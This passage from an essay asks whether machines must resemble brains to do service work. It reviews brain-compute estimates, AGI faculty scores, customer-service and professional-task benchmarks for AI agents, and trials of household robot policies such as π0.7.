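5.1 × 10¹² / (140,000 × 9 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 spikes per neuron per second.

The true average must be lower, because the brain also uses energy on synapses and on maintaining its cells. The calculation is for a fruit fly but uses a figure for the energy per spike that other researchers calculated for a blowfly neuron. Even so, it shows why a modeller should not assume that all neurons fire hundreds of times a second, as some can.

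Physics also sets an upper limit on how much the brain can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith does not regard this argument as conclusive, but partly because of it he gives less than a 10% chance that matching human performance would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software.

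Drexler reached a similar figure by comparing AI systems with the parts of the brain that do comparable work, such as recognising images or speech. If a network matches a region that makes up a known fraction of the brain, dividing the network's computation by that fraction gives an estimate for the whole. Drexler concluded that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably exceeds the brain's basic capacity. A comment on the online essay *Brain efficiency* gives a similarly low estimate of roughly one graphics processor for each copy of a brain-sized network, if a thousand copies run together.

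Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, estimates a much higher figure, 10²¹ FLOP/s, and considers even that too low. In *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, Byrnes replies that it is still an open question how much compute brain-like algorithms need. He thinks the large amount of compute used by today's most brain-like programs is weak evidence of how much they would need after years of industrial investment.

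Emulation is more demanding, because the machine has to reproduce the brain's mechanisms as well as its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modeling a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s, using either a single unit or five compartments. If human neurons take the same amount, modeling all 86 billion in a brain would take between about 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation puts a network of spiking neurons at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the electrical activity within each neuron at 10²², and a model that tracks individual molecules at about 10⁴³.

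The estimates therefore span some thirty powers of ten mainly because they measure different things. Moravec, Drexler and Carlsmith estimate how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate how much it would take to reproduce how the brain does it, at several levels of detail. Anyone who quotes 10²² as the requirement for a robot carer is assuming that the robot must copy how the brain works.

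Even the lower figures give little support to the scale reading. Carlsmith stresses that his methods estimate how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum, since the most efficient way to do a task may be unlike the brain's. A calculation that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough therefore doesn't show that a machine needs that much. He also found that computers available in 2020 covered the estimates he considered most plausible. If he is right, hardware on the brain's scale existed for years without any machine able to do the whole range of service work, so more than raw speed was needed.

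FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure, because a machine can match the brain's estimated arithmetic and still lack the memory speed or capacity an emulation requires. While running CerebroSim, LineShine sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only about 1% of the theoretical maximum for the nodes involved, partly because fetching scattered connections from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a memory limit for a mouse-sized model. A single advanced graphics processor could do the calculations fast enough, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the processor they consider has 0.288.

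### Human faculties in AI systems

AI developers may also reproduce a brain's faculties without trying to copy a brain. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested for this by adapting psychologists' tests for people. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten faculties come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities whose test results tend to rise and fall together. They scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, out of 100, with up to 10 points for each faculty.

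| Faculty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so 57 may no longer be the current level. The zero for memory storage, which is the ability to learn from recent experience and keep what was learned, is more revealing. One test checks whether a system can pick up a person's preferences or corrections and apply them later without a reminder. For example, if Rodney says on Monday that he no longer takes sugar, a carer with this ability leaves it out on Thursday.

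Weighting every ability equally makes such a gap look small. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system could score 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage, and its speed would still add 9 points to the total. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with other averages, including the geometric mean, which penalises low scores because it multiplies the scores together.

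GPT-5's ten scores, expressed as percentages, have an ordinary average of 57 but a geometric mean of zero, because its memory storage score is zero. If that score rose to 10%, the geometric mean would rise to about 49, but the ordinary average only to 58. The geometric mean is better at exposing a missing faculty, but it also makes the total depend heavily on whether a very weak faculty scores zero or slightly above it.

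Engineers can work around the gap by giving a model a long text to refer to or a database to search. Reynolds regards this as faking persistence, but on the faculties reading, any substitute that does the job counts. A database can easily store a preference such as "no sugar", but written notes may not capture the knack of calming Rodney when he is confused, which a human carer learns by practice and may be unable to describe.

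Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch out of their score, and they say it does not directly predict which jobs machines will take over. The score measures whether a model has the faculties of an educated adult, not whether a job needs them. If a model with no lasting memory matched skilled people in some service job, that would show the job doesn't require lasting memory.

### Resemblance inside the network

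A model can share a person's abilities without resembling a brain internally. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains, despite the similar terminology. Some neuroscientists have still found similarities between the activity of AI models and that of brains. In a typical experiment, people read or listen to sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and a language model processes the same sentences. The researchers then fit a formula that predicts the brain's activity from the model's, and test it on sentences they didn't use to fit it.

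Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way in 2021. The best predicted nearly all of the variation in brain responses that any model could, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict brain responses better. This suggests that training on language can lead a network towards some of the distinctions that human brains make, much as Nayebi's theorem about agents with similar abilities would imply.

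Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues disputed the method in 2024. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments in a recording look alike. If researchers divide the recording at random, many test moments lie next to moments used for fitting. Feghhi and colleagues showed that with such a split, a formula based only on the time between moments predicted brain activity better than the language models did. High scores on such tests therefore overstate the resemblance between the models and the brain, even if some of it is real.

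If the resemblance holds up, it gives the architecture reading only limited support. Two systems may track the same features of a sentence but compute them differently, and a language network is only part of a brain. The resemblance would also count against the view that engineers must study the brain first, because these networks would have become more brain-like through training on text.

### What researchers expect from emulation

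Researchers have long disagreed about whether copying the brain is a promising route to human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and philosophers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing them to choose several. Whole brain emulation received 29%, compared with 48% for cognitive science and 40% for artificial neural networks. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 46% chose emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did. The survey predates modern language models, and it asked which approaches might help, not whether any of them was required.

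Researchers who work on brain emulation are now more confident that it will eventually succeed. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that a human brain will be emulated, though this is probably still a few decades away. If so, any machine that takes over service work in the next ten or twenty years will almost certainly do it without an emulated brain.

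## Controlled tests on desk-based service tasks

Language models already do some desk work, although nobody designed them to copy a brain, and researchers have tested how well they do it. In most of these tests, the model works as an *agent*, which means it can use software tools, such as a program that looks up a customer's order, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. If an agent matches skilled people at a task, that result refutes the copy reading for that task. It also refutes the architecture reading for that task, unless any neural network counts as brain-like. The more of a job the test includes, the more such a result shows about the whole job.

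### Customers, company rules and records

Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, a test of customer service, in 2024. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions such as moving a flight to an earlier departure. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and change the records. It succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the right state and its replies contain the necessary information (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The original test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A later version adds technical support for mobile phones, in which the agent must also guide customers through steps on their own devices.

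These tasks are fairly short, averaging about three tool calls each, according to *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026). Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of them on the first try. Sierra helps develop the tests and also sells AI for customer service.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the work harder with 97 tasks at an imaginary bank. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and it learns about some of its tools only by reading those documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it instead. The simulated customer can also change the situation halfway through, for example by finding one of three lost cards after the agent has frozen them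 all.

In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the banking tasks on the first try. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so applying the rules was difficult even when agents didn't have to find them. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%. In the newest scores, from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3% and two other models are just above 50%. Artificial Analysis runs the tasks itself, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Sierra's, but they suggest that the best score has roughly doubled since March.

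It is hard to say how far this is from human performance. Reviewers worked through at least one correct solution to every banking task by hand, which shows that people can do the tasks, but not how often trained bank staff would succeed on a first try with 698 unfamiliar documents.

Sierra also found that strong agents search the documents again when the customer mentions something new, such as a medical emergency, while weak agents search once at the start and keep to their first plan. Some models also do the right thing and then add something nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a replacement card. Changing a plan and holding back an impulse are executive functions on the checklist of ten faculties. The job seems to require these functions, and language models are acquiring them to some degree.

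Speech makes the same kind of work harder. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. Voice agents have been improving quickly, and in May 2026 Barres wrote in *news* that they had closed most of the gap with text models that answer without reasoning first.

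The tests themselves have faults. *J-tau* (2026) points out that τ-bench still contains tasks that no agent could solve, and that its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance. Princeton HAL withdrew one set of *TAU-bench Airline* results because the agent's instructions included examples from the test. *Lost in Simulation* argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human customers. For instance, unlike real customers, those in the original test do not get upset.

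### One success and four successes

An agent that handles a request correctly today may mishandle the same request tomorrow, because language models choose their words partly at random. The τ-bench tests therefore also report how often an agent succeeds on all of k separate tries at the same task. If pᵢ is the chance of completing task i on one try, and there are N tasks, the two scores are

- one try: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N;
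- all of k tries: (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N.

GPT-5 achieved 85% by text. If it had the same 85% chance of success on every task, it would complete 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% of tasks on all four of four tries, and 27% on all eight of eight. If it instead always completed the same 85% of tasks and never completed the rest, its score would stay at 85% however many tries it had. If it always completed 70% of tasks and had an even chance at the other 30%, it would score 85% on one try and 70% + 30% × 0.5⁴ ≈ 72% on four.

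Measured scores lie between the extremes. The table also includes results from CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which ranks in-car assistants by how often they succeed in all three attempts.

| Test and model | One try | All tries, if every task were equally hard | All tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 (four tries) | 25.5% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Banking, GPT-5.5 (four tries) | 37.4% | 2.0% | 20.6% |
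| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 (three tries) | 68% | 31% | 53% |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 (three tries) | 67% | 30% | 58% |

The agents are much less reliable than their single-try scores suggest, but far more consistent than they would be if every task were equally hard. They must therefore fail repeatedly at some tasks and succeed repeatedly at others. Claude Opus 4.6 does slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on one try but clearly better on three, so an employer who looked only at single-try scores might choose the wrong model.

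Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful at work than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. If a company knows which requests its agent mishandles, it can send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. If it doesn't know, someone has to check all of the agent's work.

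The repeated-try score measures consistency at one task, not the chance of getting through a shift of 40 different tasks without help. If each task had an 85% chance of success and failures were independent, about one in 670 shifts would need no help.

### Work that experienced people judge

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task produces a piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and experts compare the model's version with a professional's. One task, mentioned in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, is writing an email to a dissatisfied customer.

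At the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 38.8%, CoinGeek reported. GPT-4o, released about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. These figures are a year old, and Patwardhan and colleagues found roughly linear improvement over time, so current models very probably do better. Because ties count in the machine's favour, a machine exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, it would score 55%.

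Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered far more kinds of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, wrote about 12,000 specific examples and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant a manager could use the answer without editing it, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

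The paper's title refers to two ways that machines could take over work. In a crashing wave, a model quickly goes from nearly always failing at long tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at short and long tasks together. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, in which the odds of success fall by only about a quarter (a factor of e^(−0.27) ≈ 0.76) when a task takes a person ten times as long. A model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would therefore succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. With the much steeper slope that Kwa and colleagues measured on software and research tasks, its success rate would drop to 34%.

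The leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to more than 70% between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. If this continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to give minimally acceptable answers to between 88% and 97% of such tasks by 2030, which they regard as a fast scenario. In their data, however, no model reached an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person more than about five minutes.

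### From tasks to whole projects

Agents have done much worse on whole projects. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animated videos and architectural plans. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent at launch succeeded in 2.5% of the projects, within weeks of the 47% result on GDPval. Agents have since improved a great deal on other tests, so the result is better evidence of the gap between tasks and projects than of what agents can do today.

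Part of the gap arises because a project, like a long shift, requires many things to go right. If all ten parts of a project must be acceptable and each has an independent 80% chance, the agent succeeds in about 11% of projects (0.8¹⁰). Raising the chance for each part to 95% brings this to 60%. Small improvements in the parts can therefore produce a large jump in completed projects, similar to the "crashing wave" pattern that Mertens and colleagues did not find.

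Their flat curve is compatible with this calculation because they defined length differently. They measured how long a person would need for the task, but every machine produced a single text of at most 700 words, which somebody rated as a whole. They also put all the necessary information in the request and excluded work that requires opening files or talking repeatedly with other people. Somebody had therefore already done part of the job, which was to work out the task and collect what it required.

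GDPval lies in between. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that the median GDPval task would take an expert 2.34 hours and comes with one reference file. The paper adds 83 longer tasks, with a median of four hours and six files. OpenAI has said it wants future versions of GDPval to include interactive work. Interaction matters in the banking tasks because the customer reveals relevant facts only as the conversation goes on.

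Many freelance projects also involve images, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text. An agent that scores low on such projects may do better at a week of correspondence with hotel guests.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

A common argument for the synthetic brain is that people can cope with new situations, while machines only repeat what they have learned. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this directly by placing an agent in small game-like environments where it has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things out. People can solve all of the environments, while the best model at release scored 0.50%.

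GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). That run used the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. Every company's models use the same one, so the score can be fairly compared with the 0.50%. With a custom adapter, Astra's score was nearly perfect. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which fits the adapter run better than the standard one.

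Astra is not a copy of a brain, so its September score means this test can no longer be cited, as it could in March, as evidence that only a brain copes with novelty. The score also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed material they have never seen. They could fairly reply that the material was only partly new, because developers had six months to prepare for this type of puzzle, even if they had not seen the particular worlds in the test. Each world also keeps its rules while the agent explores it, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns surroundings that keep changing. Exploring by trial and error in Rodney's house could also hurt somebody.

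The faculties reading holds up better. The adapter uses OpenAI's features to manage what stays in the model's context as it works, so the same model did far better with more help from something like working memory. This suggests that working memory matters and that ordinary software around a model can supply some of it.

### The faculties that workers say they need

Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees what mental capabilities their work requires. The employees worked in six fields, ranging from warehouse work to hospitality and client care. Each chose the five most important activities in their job, such as solving problems or building rapport. For each activity, they then imagined building a "robot helper", picked five mental capabilities for it from a list of 18, and divided 100 points among the five.

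The answers were similar across fields. Planning, knowledge of facts, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do something) received the most points for nearly every activity. Among the lower-ranked abilities, people in hospitality, sales and client care gave more weight than others to recognising emotions and working out what somebody else is thinking, and warehouse workers gave more to finding their way around.

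This common core favours one general system, which has to learn the core only once. It is weaker evidence that a job demands nearly every human faculty. Participants could choose only five capabilities for each activity, so the study would have produced five even if the work needed all 18, or only three. Prunty and colleagues also note that they measured how important each capability is, not how much of it a job requires.

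People may overlook the capabilities they use automatically. Participants seldom chose object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, but a carer without it could not look for Rodney's glasses. Object permanence was also the weakest capability in the six AI models that Prunty and colleagues tested, while factual knowledge, language and social understanding were the strongest. Those tests were mostly text, and the models had no extra software. A program that records where things are could serve much the same purpose for a machine.

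The best of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning and in controlling and combining information. Workers also ranked planning near the top. If machines need the same capabilities as people for this work, better planning should help in many jobs at once. Prunty and colleagues doubt that machines always need the same capabilities, since programmers rely heavily on planning but a model may produce the same code by recognising patterns.

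### What a job adds to its tasks

All these tests begin when somebody gives the machine a task, so they cannot show whether it would notice the wet pyjamas. They also start afresh each time, so they don't require lasting memory or measure whether the machine is better at a job after six months, as most new employees are.

Many tasks are also outside the scope of these tests. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, used language models to classify nearly 18,000 tasks from the US catalogue of occupations and found that 43.9% need a body. Mertens and colleagues report acceptable answers for 66.8% of the tasks they tested in building and grounds cleaning, but these were the parts of the job that involve text, such as planning a schedule. Physical work, including the cleaning itself, requires separate tests of robots.

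A machine that can do most tasks may still be unable to do most jobs. If every job consists of 20 tasks and a machine can do a random 90% of all tasks, it can do every task in only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the jobs. That would be its score on Nilsson's employment test, which counts jobs. An employer might still save a great deal of labour by keeping one person to do the remaining tasks from several former jobs, even if the machine could not do any of those jobs in full.

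Employers also can't tell from an aptitude test how a human applicant will behave once hired. Prunty and colleagues compare their scores to such a test, which helps an employer draw up a shortlist but does not replace the probationary period.

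## Controlled tests of robots on physical service tasks

Machines have made slower progress with tasks that need a body than with desk work.

### Why physical work is harder for machines

In the 1980s Hans Moravec observed that programmers could get a computer to play draughts like an adult but not to see and move like a one-year-old. This observation is the origin of Moravec's paradox, the idea that skills which feel effortless to people can be hard for machines. How simple a job seems to people is therefore a poor guide to how easily a machine could do it.

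*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used Moravec's paradox to score 19,000 work tasks on how open they are to automation. The scores depend partly on how much of a task people can do but not explain, and on how much training data exists. Management and scientific occupations scored highest, and maintenance, farming and construction scored lowest.

Touch is one difficulty. In Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build*, the roboticist Ayonga Hereid explains that physical contact is hard to model and harder to control, and that robot grippers lack the force feedback people have. A few minutes of cooking can involve a pan, a stove knob, a fridge door and an egg, each of which needs a different grip. Homes also vary. Engineers can fix the position of every object in a factory, but a household robot has to deal with objects it has never seen and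 follow spoken requests, as *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out.

Data are scarce too. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard data collection as the critical bottleneck for robots controlled by a single network. Language models learn from trillions of words that people wrote for other purposes, but nobody routinely records their finger pressure while making a bed. Researchers have to produce most robot data themselves, often by operating robots by remote control. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) used about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, which is as many hours as a new carer would work in ten 40-hour weeks.

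### From an instruction to a movement

Black and colleagues work at the company Physical Intelligence, which develops robot *policies*, programs that choose a robot's movements from what it senses. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a later policy from the same company. It is a vision-language-action model. Its developers started with a network that had already learned from images and text, then trained it to control robots. If someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, the system works as follows:

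1. A planning network looks at the camera images and chooses the next small step, such as opening the fridge door. A person can also give these steps by voice.
2. An image generator can draw what the cameras should see once the step has succeeded, including how the gripper should hold the handle.
3. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights processes the instruction, the drawing if there is one, the positions of the robot's joints, and current and recent images from up to four cameras.
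4. A smaller network with 860 million weights, the "action expert", uses the larger model's internal results to produce the next 50 movement commands.
5. Simple controllers drive the motors towards the commanded positions. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, and they replace the plan with a new one after 15 or 25 commands.

The action expert starts with random numbers and gradually corrects them. In training, it receives a mixture x of a demonstrated movement a and random noise ω,

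x = τa + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ lies between 0 and 1, and it learns to predict the difference between a and ω. Suppose the right movement turns a joint by 10° and the random starting value is 2°. The difference is 8°, so five corrections of 1.6° each lead to the right answer. The random start allows the network to settle on one of several good movements. If half the demonstrators reached round a glass on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements would knock it over.

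The image generator that Ai and colleagues call a world model draws only the result the robot should bring about. The theorems about general agents concern information about what would follow from each possible action, which is more demanding. Even so, the drawings were critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because its training data only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave.

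Animals also divide the control of movement. A fly's brain sends commands through descending neurons to a nerve cord, which coordinates the leg movements, and the human spinal cord handles some reflexes without commands from the brain. π0.7's design resembles this only loosely. Reflexes depend on signals from skin and muscles, whereas π0.7 receives only images and joint positions, and its developers made the action expert small so that it would run fast enough. The design satisfies the architecture reading only if any split between slow planning and fast movement counts as brain-like.

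### Trials in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, which usually took two to five minutes. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each home. They report consistent success, but they scored the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half of the dishes earned about 50% without finishing the task.

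They also tested whether training in more homes helps, using versions of the model trained on data from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance in mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. The version with 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves, so a new home was no longer much of an obstacle for these chores. This result depended on other kinds of data too. In the first phase of the full model's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as fixed robot arms and captioned pictures. Removing the data from other kinds of robot made the results clearly worse. That data from very different machines helped favours one general system over separate specialists.

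A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, with 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. It followed instructions much better than the earlier models. Across all their experiments, success rates often exceeded 90% for tasks in the training data and ranged from 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The researchers admit that they cannot always tell whether a task is new, because the training data is so large.

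Longer unfamiliar tasks required human help. The robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when only asked to do so, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained the planning network on the spoken instructions, and the robot did roughly as well alone. The robot is closer to Nilsson's "educable" system than to a new specialist for every appliance, although engineers still had to retrain it.

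The same model matched Physical Intelligence's specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour. Its training data included recordings of those specialists, and a version trained without recordings of earlier models performed worse. Data from specialist models may therefore help in training a general model that can replace them.

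These are a company's tests of its own product. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is an outside assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI, although much of its evidence also comes from company demonstrations. The table gives its findings from February 2026.

| Household task | Stage | What robots had done | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | validated in the laboratory | 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, 75% with harder items such as jeans | about 5 times slower than a person for towels, at least 10 times for jeans |
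| Tidying a bedroom | validated in the laboratory | put things away and made beds in new homes, often not at the first try | slow; films often sped up as much as tenfold |
| Cleaning a kitchen | significant limits | separate parts, such as loading a dishwasher | from about 40% slower to at least 4 times slower |
| Taking out rubbish | significant limits | carried bags, but did not take one out of an indoor bin and close it | roughly 10 times slower |
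| Cooking simple meals | early research | single skills, such as grilling meat or making a sandwich | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich |

The entry for rubbish is already partly out of date, because π0.7 can replace the bag in a bin. Rivière and Denain add that most demonstrations take place in one setting and so do not show that the robot could do the same elsewhere. They consider speed a minor problem, since a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. Speed matters more for helping Rodney out of bed, because he would be unlikely to tolerate a robot that worked at a tenth of the normal speed.

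### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that combines several of these difficulties. A robot enters a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, then work out how to use the machine.

Each of π0.7's trials covers part of this, but none combined an unfamiliar kitchen, an unfamiliar machine and no step-by-step help. The robot makes espresso about as well as a specialist, but that task was in its training data. It has worked in unfamiliar kitchens, but the researchers specified each step. The air fryer was new to it, apart from similar appliances in videos of people and in other groups' data, but a person coached it. Rivière and Denain also list unfamiliar appliance controls as an unsolved problem, even for the robots that adapt best to new homes.

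### Which occupations robots could affect

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, measured how closely 774 US occupations match what robot builders are trying to achieve. They compiled 16 robot capabilities from 78 documents and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. Adding up an ability's 16 ratings gives its score, R. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how much the job needs each ability:

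exposure = (R₁w₁ + R₂w₂ + … + R₅₂w₅₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂).

The weight w combines the ability's importance in the job with the level of that ability the job requires. Suppose only two abilities existed, manual dexterity with a score of 10 and speaking with a score of 4. A cleaning job with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 would have an exposure of (6 + 0.8)/0.8 = 8.5. A reception job with the weights reversed would have an exposure of 5.5.

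Sartor and colleagues then express the results in standard deviations above or below the average occupation. The table compares them with an older index of exposure to language-modelling software.

| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language software |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and moving materials | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Building and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
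| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sales | −1.00 | 0.62 |

The robot and software rankings of the 22 job families are almost exact opposites. Care work is near the middle for robots and only moderately below average for software, which fits a job that involves both lifting and conversation.

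High exposure does not mean that robots can do the work now, because Sartor and colleagues leave out cost, safety and the present state of the technology. They describe their measures as an upper bound. Construction and farming rank near the top of their list but near the bottom of Schaal's because Schaal counts missing data and methods as obstacles, while Sartor and colleagues ask what would follow if robot builders overcame them. Their index also treats capabilities as separable, so it cannot represent a task that needs several at once, such as lifting Rodney while talking to him and noticing that his pyjamas are wet.

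Removing touch and force sensing from the 16 capabilities changed the ranking of occupations less than removing any other capability. But the calculation measures how much a capability affects that ranking, and other capabilities, such as grasping, relate to many of the same jobs. Brooks disputes that a robot could do those jobs without touch, and the calculation does not test this.

### Brooks and the robot builders

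Brooks argued in a September 2025 essay that investors will lose a great deal of money on humanoid robots. As Deccan Herald reports, his case against their dexterity runs roughly as follows:

1. Human dexterity depends on the rich information that fingers collect through touch.
2. People have ways of recording and sharing words and images, but no comparable way of recording touch.
3. The new robot companies therefore train mainly on visual data, which lack this information.
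4. Robots trained in this way will not reach human-level dexterity.

He expects useful robots to have wheels and several arms, and probably to be built for particular purposes. He would not go within three feet of a walking humanoid, because a machine strong enough to be useful is dangerous when it falls. That danger would rule out a walking humanoid for much of Rodney's care, however dexterous it was.

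Researchers who want to scale up robot learning reply that they can add touch sensors, or use the data that a robot's joints and motors produce while a person operates it remotely. This answers the second step of the argument, but it may be expensive. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, instead rejects the standard of human-level dexterity, because he thinks a general-purpose robot can be valuable without it. Velagapudi and Brooks both have commercial interests. Brooks's company builds wheeled carts for warehouses.

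The trials partly support each side. π0.7 peels vegetables and folds shirts with two-fingered grippers and no touch signal, so much dexterous work is possible without touch data. But robots remain slower and less reliable than people at precise work. Physical Intelligence's robot takes about five times as long as a person to turn a key in a lock, and Rivière and Denain put the average success rate across the set of difficult tasks that included this one at around 52%. The trials therefore don't disprove Brooks's prediction about *human-level* dexterity. Velagapudi's reply is reasonable for folding towels, but weaker for washing or lifting a frail person, where too much force causes injury.

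### Missing brains or missing hands

The failures that Black and colleagues list seem to have several causes. The robot's trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles suggests too little variety in its training data, and its physical inability to open some cabinets suggests poor hands. At other times its arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, or it repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer while putting things away. These mistakes seem to come from missing faculties for remembering what is out of sight and keeping track of what one has done. π0.7 has a short visual memory of up to six images per camera, taken a second apart, and it matched or outperformed earlier models that engineers had tuned for particular memory tasks. Ordinary engineering can therefore supply some of the missing memory, although a few seconds of it will not help a robot find the glasses that Rodney put down yesterday.

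Two experiments come close to replacing a robot's brain while keeping its body. In the first, Black and colleagues had an expert choose each small step instead of π0.5. The robot did slightly better when π0.5 chose the steps itself. Poor planning was therefore probably not the main cause of failure on these chores, though the chores were simple and the expert may have chosen steps that suited the robot less well.

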